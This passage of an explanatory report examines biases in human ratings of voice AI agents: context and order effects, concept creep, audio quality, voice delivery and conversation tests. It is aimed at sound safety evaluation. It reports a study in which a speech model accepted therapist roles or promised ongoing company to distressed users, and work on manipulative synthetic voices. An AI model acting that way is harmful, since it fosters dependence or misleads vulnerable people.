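The system that fell by 1.28 points came last in the final test. In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a rating of 1, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. Most of their ratings were still high, though, so people who had never heard the weak systems kept some sense of absolute quality.

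Chance cannot explain such a large fall, because with 304 ratings and a standard deviation of about one point, the original score would have a standard error of only about 0.06. However, Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that this system's original rank was unreliable, because it also came last in the test of 23.

A developer comparing close rivals would welcome the rise from 2 significant differences to 25. More ratings per system can't fully explain it, since the test of 93 systems had less than half as many ratings per system as the original and still showed 11 differences among the top 11. The statistical threshold may have contributed. Cooper and Yamagishi corrected for multiple comparisons but don't say how many they counted. If they counted every pair in each test, significance would have been much easier to reach in the smaller tests, because 187 systems form 17,391 pairs and 11 systems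 form only 55. Five of the top 11 "systems" were human speakers, so some of the 25 differences may be between people and machines.

The order of the top 11 systems changed a lot between tests, but only among those the original test had not reliably separated. So a narrow test is better for deciding which of two good systems is ahead, but its scores are a poor measure of how good either one is.

Adding stronger systems lowers scores too. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) tested speech synthesizers from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, and the old systems' scores fell by a full point. Cooper and Yamagishi note that a significant difference between two of the old systems also disappeared, apparently because the better systems had pushed both scores toward the bottom of the scale. They also report that the published scores of Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesizer,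 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many other ways, but stronger competition plausibly explains part of the decline.

ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that Le Maguer, King and Harte later suggested relying on methods such as MUSHRA until something better exists. That may improve sensitivity, but the 27-point shift in Zieliński's experiment happened in a MUSHRA test.

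Software that predicts listeners' scores can inherit the problem from its training data. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) warns that such software may underrate high-quality speech if its developers ignore range equalizing.

### Contrast, order and expectation

The previous item has a particularly direct influence on a rating. After a badly broken call, a listener may rate a recording "good" because it is at least intelligible, but rate the same recording "fair" after a clean call. The same effect can occur when raters judge what an agent says. An agent that snaps at a caller may seem merely brusque to a rater who has just heard another agent recommend a dangerous dose.

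The order of the agents across a whole session also affects the ratings. Raters judge the first agent before they know what the others can do, and the last one when they are practised but tired. If agent A always comes first, nobody can tell how much of its rating is due to its quality and how much to its position.

*Can You Trust Your Ears?* examined published blind listening tests from a 15-year period and found that people who heard the same recording twice were strongly inclined to report a difference in sound quality. The tendency appeared in every test that could be checked for it, and some experimenters had designed or analysed their tests wrongly because they didn't know about it.

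An experimenter can measure how often listeners report a difference that isn't there by including a pair of identical recordings. Suppose 65 of 100 listeners report a difference between the identical recordings, and 80 report one between two real codecs. If the same 65 would have reported a difference between the codecs anyway, the other 15 come from the 35 who would not. So only about 43% of listeners (15 ÷ 35) seem to have heard a real difference, rather than the 80% the experimenter would have reported without the identical pair.

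A brand name sets a rater's expectations before the recording starts. A rater who learns that a voice agent comes from a famous laboratory may listen for signs of intelligence and forgive a long pause. If the same recording carries the name of a bank that once kept the rater on hold for an hour, the pause may confirm their belief that the bank's service is bad. Whether listeners think a voice is human or computer-generated can matter as much as who they think made it. Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, including the five human ones, and a listener who knew the truth might have rated the human voices differently.

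### When threats and ethical violations become rare

Context also shifts judgments of meaning. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to act as a research ethics committee and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments on people. A third of the proposals were clearly unethical throughout for half the students, while for the other half that share fell in steps to about 4%.

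As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students in the second group rejected more of the ambiguous ones, while the other group's standard stayed the same. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. In another experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were a threat. When the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, students began to judge faces threatening that they had previously judged harmless.

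Levari and colleagues also tested whether people could resist the shift, though only with coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people called more purple dots blue, even when warned that blue ones would become less common. Asking them to stay consistent didn't help. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a Harvard University release republished by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that being aware of the problem was not enough to prevent it, and that nobody yet knew what would.

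*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar but small effect with written descriptions of behaviour. As descriptions of clear symptoms became rare, people were more likely to say that a statement such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described mental illness. The study had 138 participants, a p-value of 0.02 and an estimated statistical power of only 65%, so it is modest evidence for the effect.

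Other researchers have found the opposite effect in simulated airport screening, where people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced at least part of the disagreement to feedback. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 study. When the same people were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the round with feedback first stayed strict in the next round and didn't widen the category.

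Correcting safety raters after every item might therefore teach them to overlook borderline harm, and never correcting them might let their idea of harm expand. Lyu and colleagues tested only colours and shapes, so their results are a reason to check for both errors but not enough to predict which will occur.

Albrecht and Spektor question whether the widening is universal, citing experiments that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also report later work by Levari in which giving the rare category a larger range reduced or removed the effect, as range-frequency theory predicts. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two further experiments that reproduced the effect in colour judgments, and the theory could account for its size.

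Ratings of harm could shift in the same way. Suppose an agent's rude reply has a true severity of 50, raters judge 11 replies at a time, and range and rank have equal weight in their ratings.

| Other replies in the set | Range position | Rank position | Judged severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five milder, five worse, from 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Nine milder, one worse, from 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 70 |
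| Nine milder, one far worse, from 0 to 250 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 55 |

When bad replies are rare, the rude reply's severity rating rises by 20 points, and including one extreme reply cancels most of that increase. None of the experiments described here used an agent's replies, so the real shift for voice agents could be much larger or smaller.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

The simplest protection against order effects is to give different raters different orders. With four agents, these four orders are enough:

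| Group of raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each agent appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. If the groups are equal in size, no agent benefits from always following a bad one. But all four groups still hear the same four agents, so if D is terrible, it can raise the ratings of the other three in every order.

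Blinding hides each agent's brand name from raters. Ideally the staff who deal with raters don't know which agent is which either, so they can't reveal it. Voice agents are harder to blind than codecs because they introduce themselves, and some have voices that people recognize. The experimenter can cut the introduction or have one synthesizer speak every agent's words, but then raters no longer judge the product that callers will hear.

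Identical pairs are useful in preference tests too. If raters choose the second of two identical replies 58% of the time, being second adds about 8 percentage points when nothing else differs. The effect may be smaller when one reply is obviously better, so subtracting 8 points from every result would be too crude.

Items shared between two tests show whether listeners used the scale the same way in both, but only for the parts of the scale those items cover. In Zieliński's experiment, ratings in the two sets agreed at the top and bottom of the scale but differed by 27 points in the middle, so an analyst who compared only the ends would have found nothing to correct. Listeners' background also matters. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) reports that one group of listeners rated the 7 kHz anchor unduly low, possibly because they were trained to hear faults but had little experience with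 MUSHRA tests.

Experimenters can also control the mix of items. For *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), listeners heard recordings in batches of five, and a pilot test was used to make each batch cover a wide range of quality. A safety evaluator could similarly fix the share of clearly harmful, borderline and harmless replies in every batch. This keeps the context steady, but the share of replies that raters flag then reflects the evaluator's mix. To estimate how often the agent causes harm, the evaluator has to weight the results for each kind of reply by how often the agent produces it.

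Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, test one system at a time, always against the same reference and one anchor. Listeners never hear rival systems, so those systems can't affect the score. In two of their experiments, the results were within 3.4 points and 0.5 points of a standard MUSHRA test, partly because Lechler and Balić had rescaled them to match its scores for the anchor and reference. The scores still depend on the choice of anchor. When Lechler and Balić replaced it with a better-sounding one, the codecs' scores fell and two codecs swapped places in the ranking.

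The most thorough way to remove the influence of other items is to have each person rate only one. Collecting 60 ratings for each of 40 replies would then take 2,400 people instead of 60. Zieliński adds that such tests may be less sensitive to differences in audio quality. Raters would still compare the reply with agents they had used at home.

Paired comparison suits systems of similar quality. Cooper and Yamagishi note that it is the extreme case of narrowing a test, because each system is compared with only one other. The result therefore applies only to that pair. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to include competing systems in their own listening test rather than quote scores from other papers, because scores from separate tests cannot be meaningfully compared.

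### Why a severity score cannot be a release threshold

A developer might decide to release an agent only if raters put the severity of its worst known reply below 60 out of 100. In the invented example, the same rude reply scored 50 in one set and 70 in another, so an agent whose worst known reply was this one would pass with the first set and fail with the second. The developer could also make the reply seem milder by replacing the worst reply in the first set with a more severe one. If that replacement had a severity of 250 instead of 100, the rude reply would score 35.

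Adding verbal labels to the scale doesn't stop the other items in a test from shifting the ratings. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, reviews 15 years of data and concludes that these methods are "inherently relative". Zielinski warns against interpreting scores by matching them to the labels at fixed points on the scale, so a mean of 3 on a five-point scale need not represent what raters in another test would call "moderate" harm.

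Raters' standard for harm can shift with the other replies in a test, even if the evaluation counts harmful replies instead of averaging their severity. Suppose 1,000 replies from an old agent include 200 that are clearly harmful and 200 that are borderline. Raters flag all the clear cases and 30% of the borderline ones, for a total of 260. The new agent produces only 20 clearly harmful replies and the same 200 borderline ones. By the old standard, raters would flag 80. But if they flag half of the borderline replies because clear cases are now rare, the total is 120. A limit of 100 flagged replies would then block the new agent, even though it produces 90% fewer clearly harmful replies.

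The stricter standard might be better, and Levari and colleagues don't say whether such expansions are good or bad. But the developer can't tell how much of the change came from the agent and how much from the raters. Mixing replies from the old and new agents in one blind test would show which one raters consider safer, though both could still be too dangerous to release.

A release rule is more reliable if it names a specific event, such as the agent telling a caller to exceed the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. A pharmacist can set that limit in milligrams before anyone hears a reply. The evaluator should still repeat a few known replies at the beginning, middle and end of the test. If raters pass a reply on Monday and flag it on Friday, their standard has changed, and the evaluator needs to find out why before comparing the two days' counts.

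## How a voice's sound affects judgments of what it says

The voice that speaks a reply and the line that carries it can both change what a rater thinks of the words, even if the rater hears no other replies. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to others.

### The same words in worse sound

Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people the same recordings of scientists with either good or poor sound. A university news release, *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear* (Gersema, 2018), describes the two experiments. In the first, 97 people watched short clips of two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor. When the sound was poor, they thought less of the talk and the speaker and rated the research as less important. In the second, 99 other people heard radio interviews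 with a geneticist and a physicist, and poor sound again lowered their opinion of the scientists and the research.

Schwarz attributes the effect to fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Listeners notice that a message is hard to follow but not why, so they judge the message more harshly.

A simpler explanation would be that listeners missed some of the words. Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) checked for this in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*. In one experiment, 205 people read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then heard one witness for the prosecution and one for the defence. The researchers added an echo to one witness's voice and varied which witness had it. They analysed only the 118 people who could correctly repeat how far each witness said the car had been from the child. These people still trusted the clear witness more, rating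 them 3.60 out of 5 on average, against 3.18 for the witness with the echo. Their opinions of the driver's guilt also moved towards the clear witness's side, though mostly when that was the defence.

Poor sound can also affect memory. In another of their experiments, listeners recognized 72% of true statements about a clear recording but 66% about an echoing one. They wrongly accepted 32% of false statements about the clear recording and 38% about the echoing one.

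*Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl, 2025) tested how the tinny sound of a cheap microphone affects judgments of the speaker. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, more than 5,100 people each heard one short script, in which the speaker applied for a job, looked for a partner or described a car accident. They judged speakers who sounded tinny to be less hireable, desirable, credible and intelligent, whether the voice was human or synthetic.

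*Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) repeated the job test with 248 people and found no significant effect. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* (Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues, 2018) found an effect in simulated video interviews with frozen pictures and static. The effect persisted in a second experiment, in which raters were warned about the bias and asked to resist it.

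The last column shows how far ratings dropped when the sound was poor, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Judgment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bild and colleagues, child witnesses | 157 | Credibility | 0.32 |
| Bild and colleagues, crash witnesses | 118 | Credibility | 0.55 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, human voice | 600 | Hireability | 0.35 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, synthetic voice | 1,200 | Hireability | 0.43 |
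| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, synthetic voice | 1,200 | Intelligence | 0.20 |
| Barnstone, both kinds of voice | 217 | Hireability | 0.14 |
| Fiechter and colleagues, no warning | 97 | Hireability | 0.42 |
| Fiechter and colleagues, with warning | 96 | Hireability | 0.47 |

Barnstone's result is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −3 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. With a standard deviation of about 24, the original drops would be about 8 points for the human voice, which is inside the interval, and 10 for the synthetic one, which is just outside it. Poor sound probably lowers ratings of what people say, but by a modest amount that depends on the setting.

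The warning experiment matters most for evaluators because it suggests that telling raters to ignore the sound is not enough. The experiment has two weaknesses. The interviews combined bad sound with bad pictures, and Fiechter and colleagues note that some raters may have treated a poor connection as a sign of an unprepared candidate. A rater could also take a crackling voice agent as a sign of a careless company, which isn't unreasonable but doesn't show whether the agent's advice is correct.

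### Different voices on a clean line

The voice itself also affects ratings when the audio quality is good. In Barnstone's test, people rated the applicant's hireability at 74 out of 100 when a human read the statement and 59 when a synthetic voice read it. This 15-point gap was much larger than the one between clear and tinny sound. In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, Mohsenin and Munz (2024) ran five studies with 3,684 people and found that listeners rated products lower when the voice describing them was not clearly male or female. The researchers attribute this mainly to listeners' unfamiliarity with such voices.

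*Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* distinguishes two sources of bias against a voice. Listeners may guess the speaker's social group and apply a stereotype, or they may think less of the speaker because they find the speech hard to follow.

An evaluator can look for the second problem by asking people to write down what each voice said. Two clean voices may not be equally easy to understand. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which 80 listeners found AI copies of human voices up to 20% more intelligible than the originals. Even listeners who understand every word can still apply a stereotype to the voice.

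### Reading a reply and hearing it

Raters who judge content from a transcript can't be swayed by the voice, but they may judge a reply differently when they read it than when they hear it.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used 100 prompts from real conversations with language models, each with two replies. One group read the replies and another heard them in a neutral synthetic voice. Both groups read the earlier part of the conversation. The 94 raters scored replies from 1 to 100, and each reply received about nine ratings in each format. Readers and listeners favoured the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

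That figure probably exaggerates the effect of the format, because two groups of readers would also often disagree about which of two almost equally good replies is better. On the prompts whose replies an AI judge scored most alike, one person's rating matched the full group's choice only about half the time. A statistical model of the individual ratings provides stronger evidence. In that model, hearing the replies shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts, typically by about 13 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001).

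Readers and listeners picked different winners on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Perhaps listeners found it harder to connect a spoken reply to earlier turns they had read.

Using transcripts also biases ratings toward longer replies. Readers and listeners both rated longer replies higher, but the advantage was about 40% larger among readers. When people explained their choices, readers wrote more about "detail" and listeners more about "help" and the "user". Callers may find a reply tedious even if it looks thorough in a transcript, so a panel of readers is a poor judge of how helpful callers will find it. Transcripts still suit questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe.

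Broukhim and colleagues also asked listeners to rate the sound quality. Listeners who rated a clip's sound higher tended to rate its reply higher too. This could be a halo effect in either direction, since people who liked a reply may have rated its sound more generously. The researchers removed offensive and distressing material, so their results don't show how the format affects judgments of harm.

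### Warmth in mental-health conversations

In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) examined potentially harmful replies from one speech model, OpenAI's gpt-realtime. They ran the model with spoken output and again with text output, so the wording of the replies could differ between the two versions, unlike in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment.

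The test used 38 scripts about nine problems, including depression, bereavement and risk of suicide, based on a World Health Organization guide. Each script has seven user turns. In the first three, the user asks for information and gives some background. In the next three, the user describes disrupted sleep or work, confides something they have told nobody else, and says that talking to the agent feels different from talking to people. In the seventh, the user asks for lasting company ("check in on me every day") in half the scripts, and asks the agent to take on a role ("be my therapist") in the other half. A synthetic voice spoke all the user's lines, sounding sadder as the disclosures became more serious.

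GPT-4o then checked the text of each reply for a promise of lasting company and for acceptance of a role such as therapist or friend. Each appeared in 58% of the spoken replies and 63% of the text replies to the final request. Such replies could encourage a vulnerable person to rely on the agent instead of other people, but testing this would take a study lasting weeks.

The difference between 58% and 63% is two scripts, with acceptance on 22 in speech and 24 in text. The reported p-value of 0.73 would result if the versions differed on eight scripts, with acceptance only in text on five and only in speech on three. In that case, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 9 points higher in speech to 20 points higher in text, so the study can't establish that the two are equally safe. Each script also ran only once in each version, and a language model can answer the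 same request differently each time. The gap was concentrated in the eight self-harm scripts, where text replies accepted more often, but eight scripts are too few to draw a conclusion from.

The delivery changed more clearly. Compared with the first three turns, the spoken replies to the final request were on average

- 4.5 seconds shorter
- 0.4 words per second faster
- 4.7 Hz lower in pitch
- 1.5 decibels quieter.

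A transcript would show that the replies were shorter, but not that they were faster, lower or quieter. Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as a move away from warmth. That is debatable, because a low, quiet voice can also sound intimate. The early turns are requests for information while the last is a request for a promise, so the delivery may have changed simply because the words did.

Kim and colleagues also had two people experienced in testing AI systems for harmful behaviour listen to 30 of the conversations. The listeners rated the warmth of the agent's voice over each whole conversation from 0 (neutral) to 3 (intimate). They barely agreed on the level of warmth, with an intraclass correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

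Their ratings did rise with the warmth that GPT-4o found in the text (rank correlation 0.50). But the raters could hear the words, so this doesn't show that the voice itself conveyed warmth. The rating instructions also gave "promising ongoing presence" as an example of an intimate voice, which describes content. Kim and colleagues had also chosen the 15 conversations with the warmest text and the 15 with the least warm, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

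The raters' notes were more informative. Both raters heard warmth in particular phrases and in later turns, and more of it in conversations about bereavement. A single rating for a two-to-four-minute conversation doesn't show where the warmth occurred, so future raters should score each turn.

The format can also affect an agent's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues put 500 medical exam questions to the model, its accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower with speech than with text. The gap was 5.1 points when the question began with an expression of fear, though the increase could be due to chance. A developer who tests only the text version may overestimate how often callers will get the right answer.

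### Equal loudness, one line and several talkers

Telephone engineers have standard ways to keep accidental differences in sound from affecting a comparison. They play all the recordings at the same loudness, send them through the same channel and use several talkers. Girard and colleagues did all three when they compared synthetic customer-service voices over a simulated telephone line. They set every recording to the same speech level, 26 decibels below the digital maximum, and chose at random which of a system's eight voices would read each actor's lines.

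Without these controls, an agent could win because its recording was louder, its microphone was better or listeners happened to like the one voice it used.

An evaluator who controls for loudness has to choose the right length of audio to adjust. Setting every turn in Kim and colleagues' conversations to the same level would erase the 1.5-decibel drop at the final request, while raising or lowering the whole conversation by the same amount would preserve it.

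These controls also leave much of the delivery intact. Girard and colleagues' telephone channel doesn't alter timing and mostly preserves the rise and fall of the voice, so a confident agent still sounds confident. The evaluator has to vary the voice deliberately to find out whether that confidence changes judgments of the content.

### Speaking every reply in every voice

In a crossed design, every voice speaks every reply. Suppose a caller who has already taken the maximum dose of paracetamol asks whether to take a cold remedy that also contains it. One reply correctly warns against the remedy, and the other says that one dose should be fine. An actor records each reply twice, once confidently and once hesitantly. Listeners then rate from 0 to 100 how safe it would be to follow the advice.

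| Reply | Confident | Hesitant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Dangerous advice | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| Average | 74 | 56 | 65 |

The average effect of content is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and that of delivery is 74 − 56 = 18 points. But the delivery average is misleading, because confidence adds only 4 points to the correct warning and 32 to the dangerous advice. The 28-point difference is the interaction between content and delivery. In this example, a confident voice makes it much harder for raters to tell good advice from bad.

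An evaluator can't detect this by comparing two finished agents. If agent A gives the correct warning hesitantly and agent B gives the dangerous advice confidently, A scores 78 and B scores 66. The evaluator sees a 12-point gap and can't tell that it would be 44 points if both agents sounded hesitant.

No rater should hear the same reply in both deliveries, because they might guess the purpose of the test or repeat their first answer. With four medical questions and four groups of raters, the evaluator can rotate the versions so that each rater hears all four combinations of reply and delivery, each on a different question. Several actors should each record the replies in both deliveries. Otherwise the evaluator might mistake the effect of one actor's voice for the effect of confidence.

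Measuring an interaction between content and delivery takes a lot of data. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each version gets 100 independent ratings, the standard error is 2.5 points for the average effects of content and delivery, but 5 points for their interaction. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of 28 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 780 ratings of each version.

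The same approach could show what the voice contributed in Kim and colleagues' conversations. One group would hear the original replies to the final request, another would hear a neutral voice speak the same words, and a third would read the replies as text. If the first group felt more strongly than the others that the agent had promised to be there for the user, the original delivery would be the likely reason. Kim and colleagues could not set the model's delivery to neutral because its interface had no controls for pitch or pace.

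### When the voice is the danger

Developers choosing between two language models should have the same voices read both models' replies, but those deciding whether to release a finished agent should test it with the voice callers will hear. In the invented example, the dangerous advice might score near 50 when read in a neutral voice, so a test with only that voice would miss the confident agent's score of 66.

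Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin could steer the choices of 36 participants. In a question-answering task meant to make people accept false information, an authoritative voice raised selection of the targeted option from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, selection rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. The manipulation often worked without participants noticing, though an exaggerated style could backfire, especially when the voice sounded urgent.

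These large effects come from only 36 people doing artificial tasks, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on the numbers. Speech may also add little persuasive power on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites large studies that found only small gains from presenting political messages as video rather than text. But even if the average effect is small, a particular voice could still make a particular false claim much more persuasive, so a safety evaluator should report the riskiest combination of voice and claim as well as the average.

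A poor phone connection can also add to the risk. In a study by Bild and colleagues, listeners remembered less of a recording when it had an echo, and trusted it less. If many of a clinic's callers have poor connections, some may forget or disbelieve a correct warning, and a test that uses cleaned-up audio will miss this. The evaluator could repeat the crossed design, replacing the two deliveries with a clear line and a bad one.

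Evaluators should treat prejudice against a voice differently. Suppose raters think a correct warning is less safe to follow when the agent has a regional accent. Callers may react the same way, so the evaluator should report the reaction, but it isn't evidence that the warning is worse. If the evaluator lowered the agent's content score because of it, developers would have a reason to remove the accent even though the warning was correct.

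## From listening to recordings to holding a conversation

Nearly all the tests described so far used recordings, so nobody could interrupt the agent, ask it to repeat a dose or get tired of waiting for an answer. Telephone engineers had the same problem and added tests in which people hold a conversation over the line.

### Faults that barely show in a recording

Suppose a telephone line delays speech by 600 milliseconds in each direction. Ann asks Ben a question, and he hears the end of it 600 ms later. He answers after 200 ms, and his answer takes another 600 ms to reach her, so she waits 1.4 seconds. The most common gap between speakers is about 200 ms, and gaps of more than a second are rare, according to *Effect of delays on telemeeting quality* (2016), a guide from the ITU's telecommunication standards branch. Ann may start talking again just before Ben's answer arrives, and each will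 then think the other interrupted. The delay would not affect how a recording of Ben's answer sounds.

Delay also makes echo more disturbing, because talkers hear their own words come back after they have said them. ETSI (1996), the European telecommunications standards body, advised network planners that connections with more than 25 ms of one-way delay generally need equipment to control echo. At delays between 150 and 400 ms, the risk of disrupted conversation grows even with that equipment, and planners should normally avoid delays above 400 ms.

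Callers tolerate a lot of delay when there is no echo. *Subjective Evaluation of Transmission Delay in Telephone Conversations* describes early Bell Labs tests on echo-free circuits. People who had experienced very long delays in these tests had no complaints about later calls at 600 ms, though they rejected some at 1,200 ms. On ordinary circuits, which had echo, customers were less satisfied with a 600 ms delay than with the much shorter delay of a normal long-distance call.

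Callers who don't notice a delay may blame the other person for its effects. Schoenenberg, Raake and Koeppe (2014), in *Why are you so slow?*, ran one experiment with three-way calls and another with pairs of strangers. Delays of up to 1,200 ms had no detectable effect on ratings of the connection. But people on the delayed calls thought their partners were less attentive, and the strangers also judged each other to be less extraverted and less conscientious.

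Callers can't tell a voice agent's processing time from network delay. If a caller waits 1.5 seconds for an answer and finds the agent inattentive, that is a fair criticism if the agent caused the whole delay, but it would mislead the developer if the mobile network caused a full second of it. The evaluator should therefore log both delays for every call.

### How a conversation test works

P.800 includes a conversation test, and ITU-T (2007) expanded on it in P.805. ETSI (2013) sets out the procedure in detail. Two people sit in separate soundproof rooms, make a practice call and then receive a task that gives them both something to say. One might play a customer renting a car and the other the clerk. In another task, their pictures are the same except that some of the numbers are in different places, and they find the differences by describing what they see.

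The two participants talk for two or three minutes, then rate the call without hearing it again. The main question is "What is your opinion of the connection you have just been using?", with the usual five answers from "excellent" to "bad". P.800 adds a yes-or-no question about whether either person had difficulty talking or hearing. Some laboratories found that this question confused people, so P.805 also offers five-point questions, such as one about how much effort it took to converse.

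The experimenter then changes the line and gives the pair a new task of the same kind. Each round takes four or five minutes, so a pair can test about 24 lines in three hours. If the line or the background noise differs between the two ends, the pair must swap rooms and repeat the test, which halves the number of lines to about 12. ETSI recommends at least 16 pairs.

At that pace, each person gives only about eight overall ratings an hour. The ratings may also be less sensitive than those from a listening test, because people are concentrating on what to say. An overall score also doesn't show whether people had trouble hearing the other person, speaking or taking turns. P.804 (ITU-T, 2017) describes a conversation test that scores these separately.

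### How the task changes the effect of delay

ETSI tested the effect of delay in 2012 with 48 native English speakers. The test included three kinds of task: everyday scenarios, identifying shapes from a partner's description, and checking lists of numbers with a partner as quickly as possible. The table gives the mean opinion scores for the connection, averaged over three codecs.

| Task | Speaker changes per minute | Weak echo, 100 ms | Weak echo, 600 ms | Strong echo, 100 ms | Strong echo, 600 ms |
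|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenario | 20 | 3.76 | 3.85 | 3.57 | 3.17 |
| Identifying shapes | 24 | 3.77 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.18 |
| Checking numbers | 59 | 3.80 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 2.78 |

With strong echo, the extra half-second of delay lowered scores by 0.4 points in everyday conversations and by 0.9 when people were checking numbers. With weak echo, it lowered scores by 0.3 points when people were checking numbers and had no clear effect on everyday conversations. Each score in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the rise from 3.76 to 3.85 could easily be due to chance. An engineer who tested only everyday conversations with weak echo might have concluded that a 600 ms delay does no harm.

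The E-model, the ITU's formula for planning networks, was inaccurate for the same connections. It predicted scores close to 1 for every connection with a 600 ms delay, but the participants' scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.0. The formula doesn't account for how quickly people take turns.

What participants know about the delay also matters. Kitawaki and Itoh (1991), in *Pure delay effects on speech quality in telecommunications*, used six tasks and concluded that a round-trip delay of around 500 ms causes callers considerable difficulty. Egger, Schatz and Scherer (2010), in *It takes two to tango*, found no significant effect on overall ratings with delays of up to 400 ms each way (800 ms round trip), even when people took turns quickly. Schoenenberg and colleagues point out that participants in the 1991 study were trained and knew about the delay, while those in the 2010 study were untrained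 and didn't know about it. They also describe an experiment in which pairs who mostly knew each other competed to check numbers fastest for a prize. Those pairs rated the connection much lower than people did in everyday scenarios with the same delay.

ITU-T criticizes both kinds of task. The short everyday scenarios hide the delay because people read much of their information from a sheet, and the random-number task is unrealistic because people don't normally exchange numbers at top speed. ITU-T recommends free conversation for studying how groups behave. It also recommends asking about the interaction rather than overall quality, with questions such as "How attentive were your conversation partners during the call?"

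A developer testing a clinic's agent can choose tasks from real calls. Reading back a booking code digit by digit requires many quick turns, which should make an agent's delays obvious. A question about opening hours takes only one exchange, so a caller may hardly notice the delay.

### Putting a listener inside a scripted call

Talking distracts people from judging a call's quality, so the ITU also has a method halfway between listening and conversing. ITU-T's *Subjective method for simulated conversation tests addressing speech and audio-visual call quality* (2014), or P.1302, describes a test in which the listener hears a call in segments, typically five of 8 to 12 seconds each, that follow a story. After each segment, the listener answers a short question, often multiple choice, about what the speaker said. At the end, the listener rates the whole call.

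The questions make people attend to the message, as a caller would, while everyone still hears the same words. The experimenter can degrade only one part of the call and see how much that lowers the rating of the whole call. But the listener's answers don't affect what comes next, so nobody can interrupt or wait for a reply. Testing echo and delay still requires a real conversation.

This format would suit an agent that gives instructions. An evaluator could play a call where the agent explains how to take a medicine, pausing the recording after each step to ask listeners what the caller should do next. If 8 of 40 listeners answer "fifty milligrams" when the agent said "fifteen", the evaluator has found a dangerous fault that an overall rating of "good" might have hidden.

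### Standard tests for talking machines

ITU-T's *Subjective quality evaluation of telephone services based on spoken dialogue systems* (2003), or P.851, replaces the human partner with an automatic telephone service. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person plays all or part of the system, so developers can find out whether callers like a dialogue before building it. The questionnaires cover topics such as how friendly the system was, how well it handled misunderstandings and how long the call seemed.

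Möller (2004), in *A New ITU-T Recommendation on the Evaluation of Telephone-Based Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explains that P.851 groups the influences on quality by whether they come from the system, the service or the user. Möller also says that it gave too little analytic information about how particular features of a system affect overall quality. A caller who disliked the call may not know whether the speech recognition or the wording of the questions was to blame. ITU-T (2005) added definitions of measures that developers can take from call logs, covering the flow of the dialogue, the behaviour of both sides and the performance of the speech technology.

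ITU-T's *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022), or P.852, follows the same pattern for typed conversation. Participants come to a laboratory and use the chatbot for a realistic task set in advance. They answer questions about their background, each interaction and their overall impression. For chatbots that speak, P.852 refers experimenters to P.851, so the ITU's main test of this kind for voice agents dates from 2003.

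P.852 does cover content, as its list of quality aspects includes the information the chatbot provides, along with the communication, the chatbot's behaviour and its overall acceptability. But like P.851, it relies on participants' opinions, and its list doesn't include harm.

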